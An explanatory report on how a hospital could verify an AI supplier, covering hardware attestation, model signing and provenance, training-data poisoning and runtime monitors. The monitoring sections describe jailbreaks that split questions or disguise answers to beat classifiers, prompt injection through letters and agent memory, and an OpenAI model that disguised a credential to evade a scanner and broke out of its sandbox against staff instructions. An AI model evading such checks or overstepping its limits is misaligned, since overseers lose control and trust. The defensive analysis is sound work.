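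A vendor may still fix a flaw it considers out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD disclosed another attack that requires physical access and falls outside its threat model, but this time it issued firmware fixes as an extra defence. It released the fixes between November 2025 and April 2026 and published the bulletin that August. A verifier can reject machines with older firmware. For server processors, the bulletin also lists a "Platform Info Bit", presumably a flag that verifiers can check in the attestation report.

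AMD's published threat model also excludes some software attacks, including the side channels shown in the paper *SNPeek*. A malicious host can exploit them without stealing a key or changing a measurement, so the quote remains correct while information leaks.

When a key is stolen, the chip maker normally revokes its certificate, and verifiers that check the revocation list then reject quotes signed with that key. But someone has to discover the theft first, and a careful attacker may use the key for years unnoticed. If an entire generation of processors is vulnerable, an attacker who loses one key to revocation can extract another from a different machine. Intel's announcement and AMD's two bulletins on physical attacks do not mention revoking any keys.

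A more practical defence is to control who can touch the hardware, but a standard Intel quote doesn't show where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that Google's published firmware, run on a machine in a private basement, would produce evidence that looks the same as evidence from Google's data centre.

Intel has published a specification, Platform Ownership Endorsement, to fill this gap. The company operating a machine signs a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the quote. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, so old endorsements no longer match. Someone who stole a key before the reset could still sign quotes under the old identity, but a verifier that required a current endorsement would reject those quotes. When the post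 appeared, Intel had not released the tools needed to use the specification, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

An endorsement would help the hospital if a large cloud company housed the server and the hospital trusted that company's guards and locks more than it trusted the supplier. It would help much less if the supplier owned the building and signed the endorsement. The hospital also has to trust the chip maker to protect its root keys. The post's author suspects that Intel and AMD keep copies that a government could demand, but calls this speculation.

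### Recomputing the answers

Some checks do not depend on the chip's key. The hospital could send the same work to several operators and compare the answers. As the Ritual author points out, one honest operator is enough to expose a difference. But each additional operator is another company that sees patients' letters.

An auditor with a trusted machine could instead rerun a random sample of the letters through the approved model. Before the auditor chooses the sample, the supplier would commit to a log of letters, replies and settings, for example by publishing the log's hash. The supplier must not know in advance which letters the auditor will choose, or it could answer only those honestly.

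If the supplier used the wrong model for a share s of replies and the auditor could recognise every such reply, the chance of missing them all in a sample of n would be:

chance of missing = (1 − s)ⁿ

If the wrong model produced 1% of replies, an auditor who repeats a sample of 300 will miss it about 5% of the time. If it produced 0.1%, the auditor needs to repeat about 3,000 replies for the same confidence. Repeating 300 replies out of 100,000 takes roughly 0.3% of the original computation, plus the expense of keeping a suitable machine. The auditor also needs the model's weights and permission to read the letters.

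The same prompt may produce different replies in two honest runs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.6 and "Wednesday" 0.4, two honest runs will choose different days 48% of the time. To repeat the choice, the auditor needs the sampling settings and the exact state of the random number generator when the reply began. Sokolov notes that the generator's seed is enough to recover that state only if the software resets the generator for each reply and always uses the same algorithm.

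Even with the same random numbers, the arithmetic can differ. Computers store most fractional numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and must add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum rounds back to 1,000, and so does the second, giving 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the small numbers first make 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

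A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the order in which it adds the numbers can change with the type of GPU, the software version or the number of requests it handles together. Changing the order causes small rounding differences, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the reply may diverge. Exact recomputation therefore requires what Sokolov calls a pinned numerical pipeline, which in practice means closely reproducing the supplier's hardware and software.

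In a looser method, the auditor feeds the letter and the recorded reply into the approved model and checks whether each token was reasonably probable, allowing for small numerical differences. This should be faster than generating the reply again, because the model can process a finished text in parallel instead of producing it token by token. The tolerance is hard to set, because honest suppliers fail if it is too tight, and a slightly compressed version of the model may pass if it is too loose.

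### Proving a computation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof would let the hospital check a reply without repeating the computation or seeing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the approved weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For each reply, the supplier produces a proof that a model with those weights generated it from the given input. The hospital's software can verify the proof without trusting the supplier's hardware, because the proof's security depends on mathematics instead of a key inside a chip.

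Proof systems work with exact equations over whole numbers, so engineers usually have to replace a model's floating-point arithmetic with whole-number approximations. Everyone then gets the same result, but the proof covers only the converted model, not the original version, which the supplier might serve for speed. If the proof covers the token probabilities but doesn't show that the random numbers used for sampling came from an agreed source, the supplier can still choose the tokens.

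The main obstacle to routine use is that producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the reply, and the amount grows with the size of the model. Sokolov mentions such proofs as a complement to hardware attestation but gives no figures for them. For now, a supplier could more plausibly prove occasional replies chosen by an auditor than every reply it sends.

Neither recomputation nor a proof shows that the letters stayed private. A supplier could run the right model, prove it, and still keep a copy of every letter. To rule that out, the hospital has to rely on the TEE and on whoever guards the machine.

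## Tracing where a model and its software came from

Hardware evidence can tie a server to a particular file, but the hospital needs provenance records to learn who made that file and what went into it.

Suppose a developer trains the hospital's model on medical letters and publishes it on a model hub, a website for sharing models and datasets. Another company compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware, and the supplier installs the compressed copy. Complete records would cover every step:

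| Step | What to hash | Who signs | What a later user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | The dataset and the cleaning program | Whoever prepared the data | Whether the trainer names this exact dataset |
| Training | The dataset, the training program, its settings and the finished weights | Whoever ran the training | Which inputs the signer claims to have used |
| Release | The weights and every file that comes with them | The developer | Whether anyone has changed the files since |
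| Compression | The original files, the compressed files and the settings | The company that compressed the model | Who made the copy and, by repeating the work, whether it is faithful |
| Deployment | The files on the server | The server's hardware | Whether they match the approved copy |

Few models come with signed records of their origins. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the unsigned labels that uploaders fill in for models on Hugging Face, the main hub for openly available models. Across 1,922,385 models, the labels listed training datasets for only 7.1% and a parent model for 29.6%, though a model trained from scratch has no parent.

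### Signing the released files

Developers already have working tools for the release step. Besides the weights, a release usually includes a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for signing all of these together. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user's program hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest, so the check fails if any listed file has changed.

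The user must also know whose key made the signature. The format accepts a company's own certificate, a plain key pair or Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that account. The user then checks that it is the expected account. The signer has no long-term key that could be stolen, but anyone who takes over the account can sign.

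Signing only a model's weights leaves the other files in the release unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the template and settings files, which many projects edit after signing. The attack changes the model's behaviour while the signature on the weights stays valid. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would stop the attack, but the paper reports that open hubs rarely do this.

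### What publishers sign

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that, since March 2025, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The user downloads the signature and NVIDIA's certificate from the same catalogue as the model. Someone who took over the catalogue could replace all three, so a careful user would keep a separate copy of the certificate. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on that copy proves that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match Meta's originals.

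IBM signs its Granite language models. When it announced Granite 4.0, it described signing all the released weights on Hugging Face as a new practice, and IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing an experimental feature that may change. Users check versions up to 4.2 against an IBM identity in Sigstore. From version 5.0, they use a certificate chain from DigiCert, a commercial certificate company, and compare it with fingerprints on IBM's website.

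Google has tried signing models on Kaggle, its model hub. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signed models automatically during upload, using the uploader's account. This lets users distinguish Meta's account from an impostor's. OpenSSF calls the work an experiment, so some models on Kaggle may not be signed.

A signature helps only if the supplier's server checks it. Servers on Kubernetes commonly download the model at start-up, after the cluster has finished its security checks, without verifying the files. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes that KServe, a widely used serving platform, check the hash or signature during the download and reject files that fail. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards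 added up to 53%. The proposal is still under review. Even if KServe adopts it, an administrator with access to the running system could alter the files after the check.

### Compressed copies

Compression breaks the link between the developer's signature and the running model. The usual method, quantisation, stores weights with fewer bits, which changes the file's hash. The company that compressed the model can sign its copy, but this proves only who made it. To confirm that the copy is faithful, someone must repeat the quantisation from the signed original and get exactly the same file.

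Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether this was possible for 198 of the most-downloaded collections of GGUF files, a common format for compressed models. None recorded all the necessary information. They lacked details of the build environment, such as the processor type and compiler settings, for which the format has no field.

They also tried to reproduce compressed files from four collections with unusually full descriptions. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the main 4-bit format. After adding two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors and five on Arm processors. The missing details were how the compiler rounds when it combines a multiplication with an addition and, for some models, how many bits each part of the model receives.

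Changing a single compiler setting from its default can remedy this problem. The change produced identical files on all the platforms tested and worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. Until suppliers adopt something like it, the hospital should test the exact compressed file that will run and keep its hash.

### How someone built the software

The guardrail and the serving program also need provenance. When a developer turns source code into a finished program, a build attestation records the inputs, the process and the result. The in-toto framework connects such records across several steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps in order and states who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then signs the hashes of its input and output files. A checker confirms that the authorised people signed and that the output of one step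 is the input of the next. The final hash can serve as the reference value for the program on the hospital's server.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it is to forge build records. Its build levels are:

- Level 1: a record of the build exists, but it may be unsigned.
- Level 2: a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- Level 3: the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building.

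A higher level makes forgery harder but doesn't make the source code safe. Early in 2026, attackers compromised a component in the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, and published a version that stole cloud credentials. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) uses the case to show how a compromised pipeline can attach valid signatures to malicious code.

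The software in an AI system has more parts than anyone can track by hand. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that together could make up such a system. The projects depend, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages, and the whole collection contains about 392 million lines of code.

A bill of materials is an inventory of such components, and an AI bill of materials can also list models, datasets and their intended uses. If researchers find a flaw in one package, the hospital can search the inventory to see whether its agent is affected. Signing the inventory shows who compiled it, but not whether anything is missing.

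It is also hard to record in an inventory how models descend from one another. A developer can make a new model by averaging the weights of several others, or by training a small model to imitate a large one. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but nobody could list those models automatically. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that today's bills of materials describe individual items without connecting them, and that in-toto and SLSA cannot represent a model that descends from several parents through a training process that never repeats exactly.

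### Transparency logs

A developer could show one signed record to the hospital and a different one to a regulator, or quietly withdraw a record that had become embarrassing. A transparency log is a public, append-only list in which readers can detect whether entries have been deleted or altered. Many logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

The toy hash function from earlier, the remainder after division by 97, is enough to show how this works. Suppose a log has four entries with these hashes: the dataset record (14), the training record (35), the model's release (48) and the guardrail's release (62). The operator combines them as follows:

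- Dataset and training: 1435 → 77
- Model and guardrail: 4862 → 12
- Root: 7712 → 49

The operator signs and publishes the root, 49. To prove that the log includes the model's release, the operator sends the hospital an inclusion proof of two numbers, 62 and 77. The hospital hashes its own copy of the release record to get 48, then calculates 4862 → 12 and 7712 → 49, which matches the root. If its copy had been an altered record with hash 53, the same steps would have given 5362 → 27 and 7727 → 64, which does not match. The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

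The hospital can also check that nobody has rewritten older entries. When the log held only the first two records, its root was 77. If the hospital saved that number, the operator can now send 12, and the hospital can confirm that 77 and 12 combine to give 49.

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. Readers can catch this by comparing the signed roots they received, but they can't tell from this comparison whether an entry was true when submitted.

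### Atlas

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, combine these tools with hardware attestation to record a model's whole history. Each company that processes data or trains models runs an attestation client, a program that gathers evidence about its work. For each step, the system works as follows:

1. The client hashes the incoming files and asks a verification service to check them. The service checks the signatures, compares the hashes with reference values, examines the hardware evidence from earlier steps and traces the history as far back as its policy requires.
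2. The step runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The client checks this environment beforehand, then records changes to the data, settings and weights during the work.
3. The client produces a record containing the hashes of the inputs and outputs and details of the system. It signs the record with a key generated in the TEE.
4. The new record includes the hash of the signed record behind each input that passed verification. This chain lets a checker follow a model back to its data.
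5. The client sends the record to a transparency log, which also stores the reference values.

If a training company replaced the medical letters after cleaning, the new files would not match the cleaning record. The hospital could detect this without seeing the letters, because the records contain only their hashes. A data owner can also encrypt its files and decide who may open them.

The prototype runs on Intel TDX and extends Rekor, Sigstore's log. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by further training two existing models: BERT, a language model, and BGE reranker, which ranks search results. The prototype added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from creating the records. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half. The team calls these performance tests preliminary.

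These results provide little evidence about training a large model today. The prototype's hardware evidence doesn't cover GPUs, and support for training across several TEEs remains future work. The prototype also puts the verification service inside the client, so the company under examination runs its own verifier. The full design separates the client from the verification service, but it assumes that the verifiers and the transparency service are honest. It also leaves physical and side-channel attacks on the TEE out of scope.

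### A valid history of a poisoned model

Even with complete records, the hospital could receive a poisoned model. An attacker might add letters to the training data that teach the model to approve any prescription request containing a certain phrase. If this happens before anyone hashes the dataset, every later record can be accurate even though the model is poisoned. The attack may also be cheap. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research showing that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical for $60.

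An attacker could instead take over the training machines. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the resulting model would still have a valid chain of attestations, because the compromised system produces them. With ordinary software, another party could detect the tampering by rebuilding the program and comparing hashes. Repeating a training run normally gives different weights even when everyone is honest, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto move trust from the model to whoever attests to it.

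One proposal is to check every step that can be repeated exactly, such as data cleaning and file conversion, so that only the training itself needs other evidence. Liu and Tsai's results show that even these checks require better records.

One proposal for verifying the training itself is statistical re-execution, in which an auditor repeats the training and checks whether the original model falls within the range that honest runs produce. This could expose a trainer who skipped half the work, but it could easily miss a backdoor that changes only a few answers. If the data was already poisoned, the auditor's run would produce the same backdoor. Liu and Tsai found a similar weakness when they compared quantised files statistically. Random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from honest differences, and a targeted change escaped detection. Repeating a large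 model's training even once may also cost too much.

Another proposal is to run the training inside TEEs, as Atlas does, so that the hardware attests to the program and its inputs. This makes it harder for the machine's operator to substitute another program. Attestation doesn't help if the approved data is poisoned, and an attacker with a stolen signing key could forge the evidence. Cesarano and Monperrus say that neither statistical re-execution nor hardware attestation yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

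*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise for older GPUs that have no confidential mode. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU keeps the model and controls its updates, while an untrusted GPU does the heavy calculations. The TEE repeats a random sample of those calculations to check for tampering. This can miss rare tampering, although an attacker might need to alter many steps to plant a backdoor.

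Provenance is more useful once someone has discovered the poisoning. If the records identify the dataset, investigators can find the other models trained on it and tell their users. The hospital would still need model tests or monitoring to discover the poisoning.

### Firmware and the machines underneath

Hardware also has a supply chain. Network cards and management chips run firmware, which their makers update throughout the machine's life. NVIDIA runs a public service with reference values for its network cards, listed by model and firmware version. A verifier can use these values in the same way as those for GPUs. A match shows that the card reports firmware NVIDIA has released, but that firmware may still have flaws.

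A server's baseboard management controller is a small computer that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the main system is off. NVIDIA warns that these controllers often use third-party firmware and fall outside normal security monitoring, so a compromise can be difficult or impossible to detect.

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated how an attack through such hardware could change a model's answers. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN wire story, describes the attack in general terms. The attacker needs network access to the management controller or to a data processing unit, a chip that handles data-centre traffic, and certain protections must be switched off. The attacker can then change the model's weights in memory in less than a minute. In one demonstration, the altered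 model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

Signatures on the model files would not reveal such an attack, because the files on disk remain unchanged. A TEE should make this kind of memory access much harder, but the news story doesn't say whether Eclypsium tested a server in confidential mode.

Much of this account comes from companies with an interest in it. Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware and hardware, and *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), published on Eclypsium's website, presents NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. NVIDIA told CNN that the scenarios were hypothetical, that the industry already knew about the risks and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible, though one said the attacks were essentially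 the same as earlier direct memory access attacks.

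## Monitoring what a running model does

Hardware quotes and signed records describe a model before it reads a letter. To learn what the model then does, the hospital needs a behavioural monitor, which can read five kinds of signal:

| Signal | What it could show the hospital | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies | A reply that mentions another patient | A record that the agent opened but did not quote |
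| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text | A request of a kind that the monitor has learned to recognise | Misuse unlike anything in the monitor's training examples |
| Written reasoning | A plan to follow instructions hidden in a letter | A plan that the model never writes down |
| Tool calls | An attempt to email a record to a stranger | Whether anyone authorised the action |
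| Operating-system events | A program opening a forbidden file | The meaning of the data it reads and sends |

### Why most alerts can be false

Developers usually report two figures for a monitor. The detection rate is the share of harmful interactions it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. The hospital can't work out from these figures alone what share of alerts are correct, because that also depends on how rare harmful interactions are.

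Suppose the supplier serves many hospitals and handles 10 million interactions, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

- True alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alerts that are right: 90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

At five minutes per alert, staff would spend about 840 hours finding 90 cases. Detecting every case would raise the share of correct alerts only to 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 8%.

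Running a second, more careful check on only the flagged interactions can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for a monitor that uses such a check to decide whether to block actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A language model first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons step by step about anything it flagged. The second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also cleared some dangerous actions by mistake, so the detection rate fell from 93.4% to 83%.

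The second check kept about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the true ones. In the example, the same proportions would leave 80 true alerts and about 470 false ones. About one alert in seven would be correct, and reviewing them all would take 46 hours. The real improvement could be smaller, because the few false alarms that pass a strict first stage may be the hardest to clear. A second stage also cannot recover the ten cases the first stage missed. Anthropic therefore sets its first stage to err on the side of blocking.

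### Requests and replies

A simple guardrail uses one classifier for incoming text and another for outgoing text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to bypass this guardrail. The team, all at Anthropic, uses its classifiers to stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces of text, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to assemble it. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker asks for an answer in code words. If the model calls dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", a filter that checks only the answer won't flag it. These attacks also make the model less capable. Two attacks that combined scattered questions with disguised answers cut the model's score on a difficult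 science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the reply as the model writes it. The hospital's guardrail would need the same context, because a blood test result that is a correct reply to one patient would breach privacy if sent to another. The exchange classifier required about 50% more computation than the pair.

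To test both systems, the team invited people to find a single method that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and produced at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would. The testers found 13 such methods against the pair of classifiers in about 695,000 attempts, and two against the exchange classifier in about 226,000.

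### Internal activations

Running a second language model on every exchange takes a lot of computation. A linear probe takes much less because it uses activations that the main model has already computed. It multiplies them by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

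The score can jump for a single harmless word, so the monitor smooths it. A common rule is:

running score = ½ × new score + ½ × previous running score

If four tokens score 0, 8, 0 and 0, the running score goes 0, 4, 2, 1. If three tokens in a row score 8, it goes 4, 6, 7. If the alarm threshold is 5, only the second sequence triggers an alert.

In Anthropic's production design, a probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

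Most of the saving comes from that first step. An earlier version used a small language model as the first stage, which cost a third as much as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking the cost of running the second stage on everything as 1, the costs are:

- Small model first: 1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43
- Probe first: almost 0 + 0.055 ≈ 0.055

The difference is about eightfold, as the team also reports. The new system uses about 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and other software improvements.

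Nobody has reported how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, so the false-alarm rate cannbe calculated from the 0.05% flag rate alone. At that flag rate, the example of 10 million interactions would produce 5,000 refusals. Even if these included all 100 harmful cases, 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no method that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. At the rate they found vulnerabilities in the original pair of classifiers, that many attempts would have turned up 3.7 on average. Even if the rate had not changed, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time.

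Google also uses probes, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared a probe with a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, doing the same job. Both read only the requests. Their errors depended heavily on the type of request:

| Type of request | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
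|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short, direct attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model disguised as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost over 10,000 times less to run. Using Flash only when the probe was uncertain cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash alone and gave a lower overall error, although the margins of error were wide. When setting the alarm threshold, the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 70,000 false alerts in 10 million interactions.

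The design of a probe matters most for long texts. A probe that averaged its score over the whole request missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The probe in the table, which scores the most suspicious short stretch instead, missed 3.0%.

A hospital cannot easily add a probe itself, because it needs access to the model's activations, which hosted services rarely offer, and examples of the misuse it wants to catch. A probe trained on one model's activations may also need retraining when the supplier changes the model.

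### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. An agent that reads a letter containing hidden instructions may write, before it opens any records, that it intends to follow them. Monitoring this text can sometimes reveal why an agent did something, which the action alone may not show.

OpenAI uses such a monitor on the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, reads the agents' reasoning and tool calls, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to read.

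The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported. This is encouraging, but the detection rate is still unknown because nobody knows how many cases both missed. The monitor reads a session only after it has ended, so at the hospital, a reply with the wrong patient's data would already have gone out.

OpenAI has not said what this monitoring costs, but close supervision of agents appears to need a lot of computing power. In August 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

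Reading a model's reasoning works only if the text reflects what drives the model's actions. A model may leave out the step that matters or give a harmless explanation for a harmful action. OpenAI reports reduced reasoning monitorability for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists reasoning monitorability as a separate way to verify AI systems in use. On a four-step scale, a second rater placed it one step further from routine use than Ansari did.

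### Tool calls

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code decides whether to allow a command before it runs, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved, and removes the results of tool calls so that instructions hidden in a file do not reach the monitor. If a hospital used a similar monitor, an attempt to email records to a stranger would look unauthorised even if a letter the agent had read contained instructions to send them. Without the results of tool calls, however, the monitor may be unable to distinguish a record number the agent found in a database from one it made up.

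The full monitor missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. The monitor also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

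A false alarm in this system usually leads to one retry, because the agent learns why the monitor blocked the action and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with human reviewers. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for permission. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product. Still, hospital staff who review thousands of alerts, nearly all of them false, could tire in the same way.

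The measured detection rate also depends on the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the monitor with artificial examples, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of an experiment on 253 actions, reports that the monitor missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. The experiment placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to probe the boundary between them, so it was harder than ordinary use. The hospital would learn more from a test on its own kinds of letters than from any of these figures.

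The monitor's exceptions would also need to change. Claude Code lets the agent read files without consulting this monitor, because reading cannot alter anything. That saves time and computation in programming, but opening the wrong patient's record at the hospital is a breach even if nothing is changed.

### Sequences of actions

An agent can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for long periods. The model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a scanner detected an access credential in its command and blocked it. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the complete credential was never visible to the scanner. It stated in both its reasoning and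 its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

In another case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the task's public instructions asked participants to post on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After an hour of trying, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and posted on GitHub.

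OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. If the model appears to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also retrained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and that every miss was of low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if the command had not timed out. A hospital might rate that miss as more severe. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, and OpenAI gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or cost.

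A monitor that reads a whole session can still miss an attack spread over several sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. For example, a patient's letter in March could plant a false note in the agent's memory that misdirects a reply in May. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests for attacks across sessions, although one person did all the classification. Without such a benchmark, suppliers have no common way to show that their monitors would catch these attacks.

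### Operating-system events and AEGIS

A program must ask the operating system to open a file or contact a server. These requests, known as system calls, give a monitor evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. AEGIS, a prototype that Li and colleagues built for scientific computing clusters, uses them to detect the hijacked agents described earlier. Its designers assume that some hidden instructions will succeed and try to limit the damage. The system works as follows:

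1. Each agent receives a constraint profile before it starts. The profile states which files, servers and tools the agent may use, how much data it may send, how long it may run, and whether it may share data with other projects or agents. A user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model draft one from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker cannot substitute a looser one.
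2. A collector on each machine records six kinds of system call: opening a file, reading, writing, connecting to a server, sending data and starting a program. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.
3. Every second, the collector sends a signed bundle to a central verifier. The bundle contains the agent's access log, counts of the data it moved and a hash of its process state. The verifier also issues random challenges to prevent delayed reporting.
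4. The verifier compares each bundle with the profile and records its decision in a log that reveals tampering.
5. The verifier also compares agents across the cluster. If one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it, the verifier raises an alert, because hijacked agents could use the file to pass data to each other.
6. The response depends on the severity of the violation. AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

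Li and colleagues tested the working AEGIS system on a single server against four classes of attack. The attackers hid instructions in shared data files, left them in a temporary folder used by several jobs, compromised a tool, or made two agents cooperate to leak data. AEGIS detected each class in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds.

That delay mostly reflects the test design, because the team launched each attack about halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay rose to five seconds. In the one-second tests, the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected the attack, which is enough for a patient's name and diagnosis.

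AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions in six workflows, but this test used a controlled simulation, not the complete working system. The sample is also too small to show that false alarms are rare. A monitor that wrongly flagged 7% of harmless actions would still have about a 5% chance of raising no alerts on 42 of them.

In the simulation, AEGIS missed the cooperating pair without the comparison between agents, and missed the compromised tool without an optional layer that searches for known attack phrases. A version that checked only file paths detected none of the four attacks. Ordinary alternatives, such as network filters and strict sandboxes, detected at most two.

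The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at the default interval. Recording system calls adds more overhead. In tests that did nothing but open or read files, opening took 24% longer and reading took 28% longer. Real programs spend much of their time on other work, and the overhead for a simulated group of 500 agents was about 4%.

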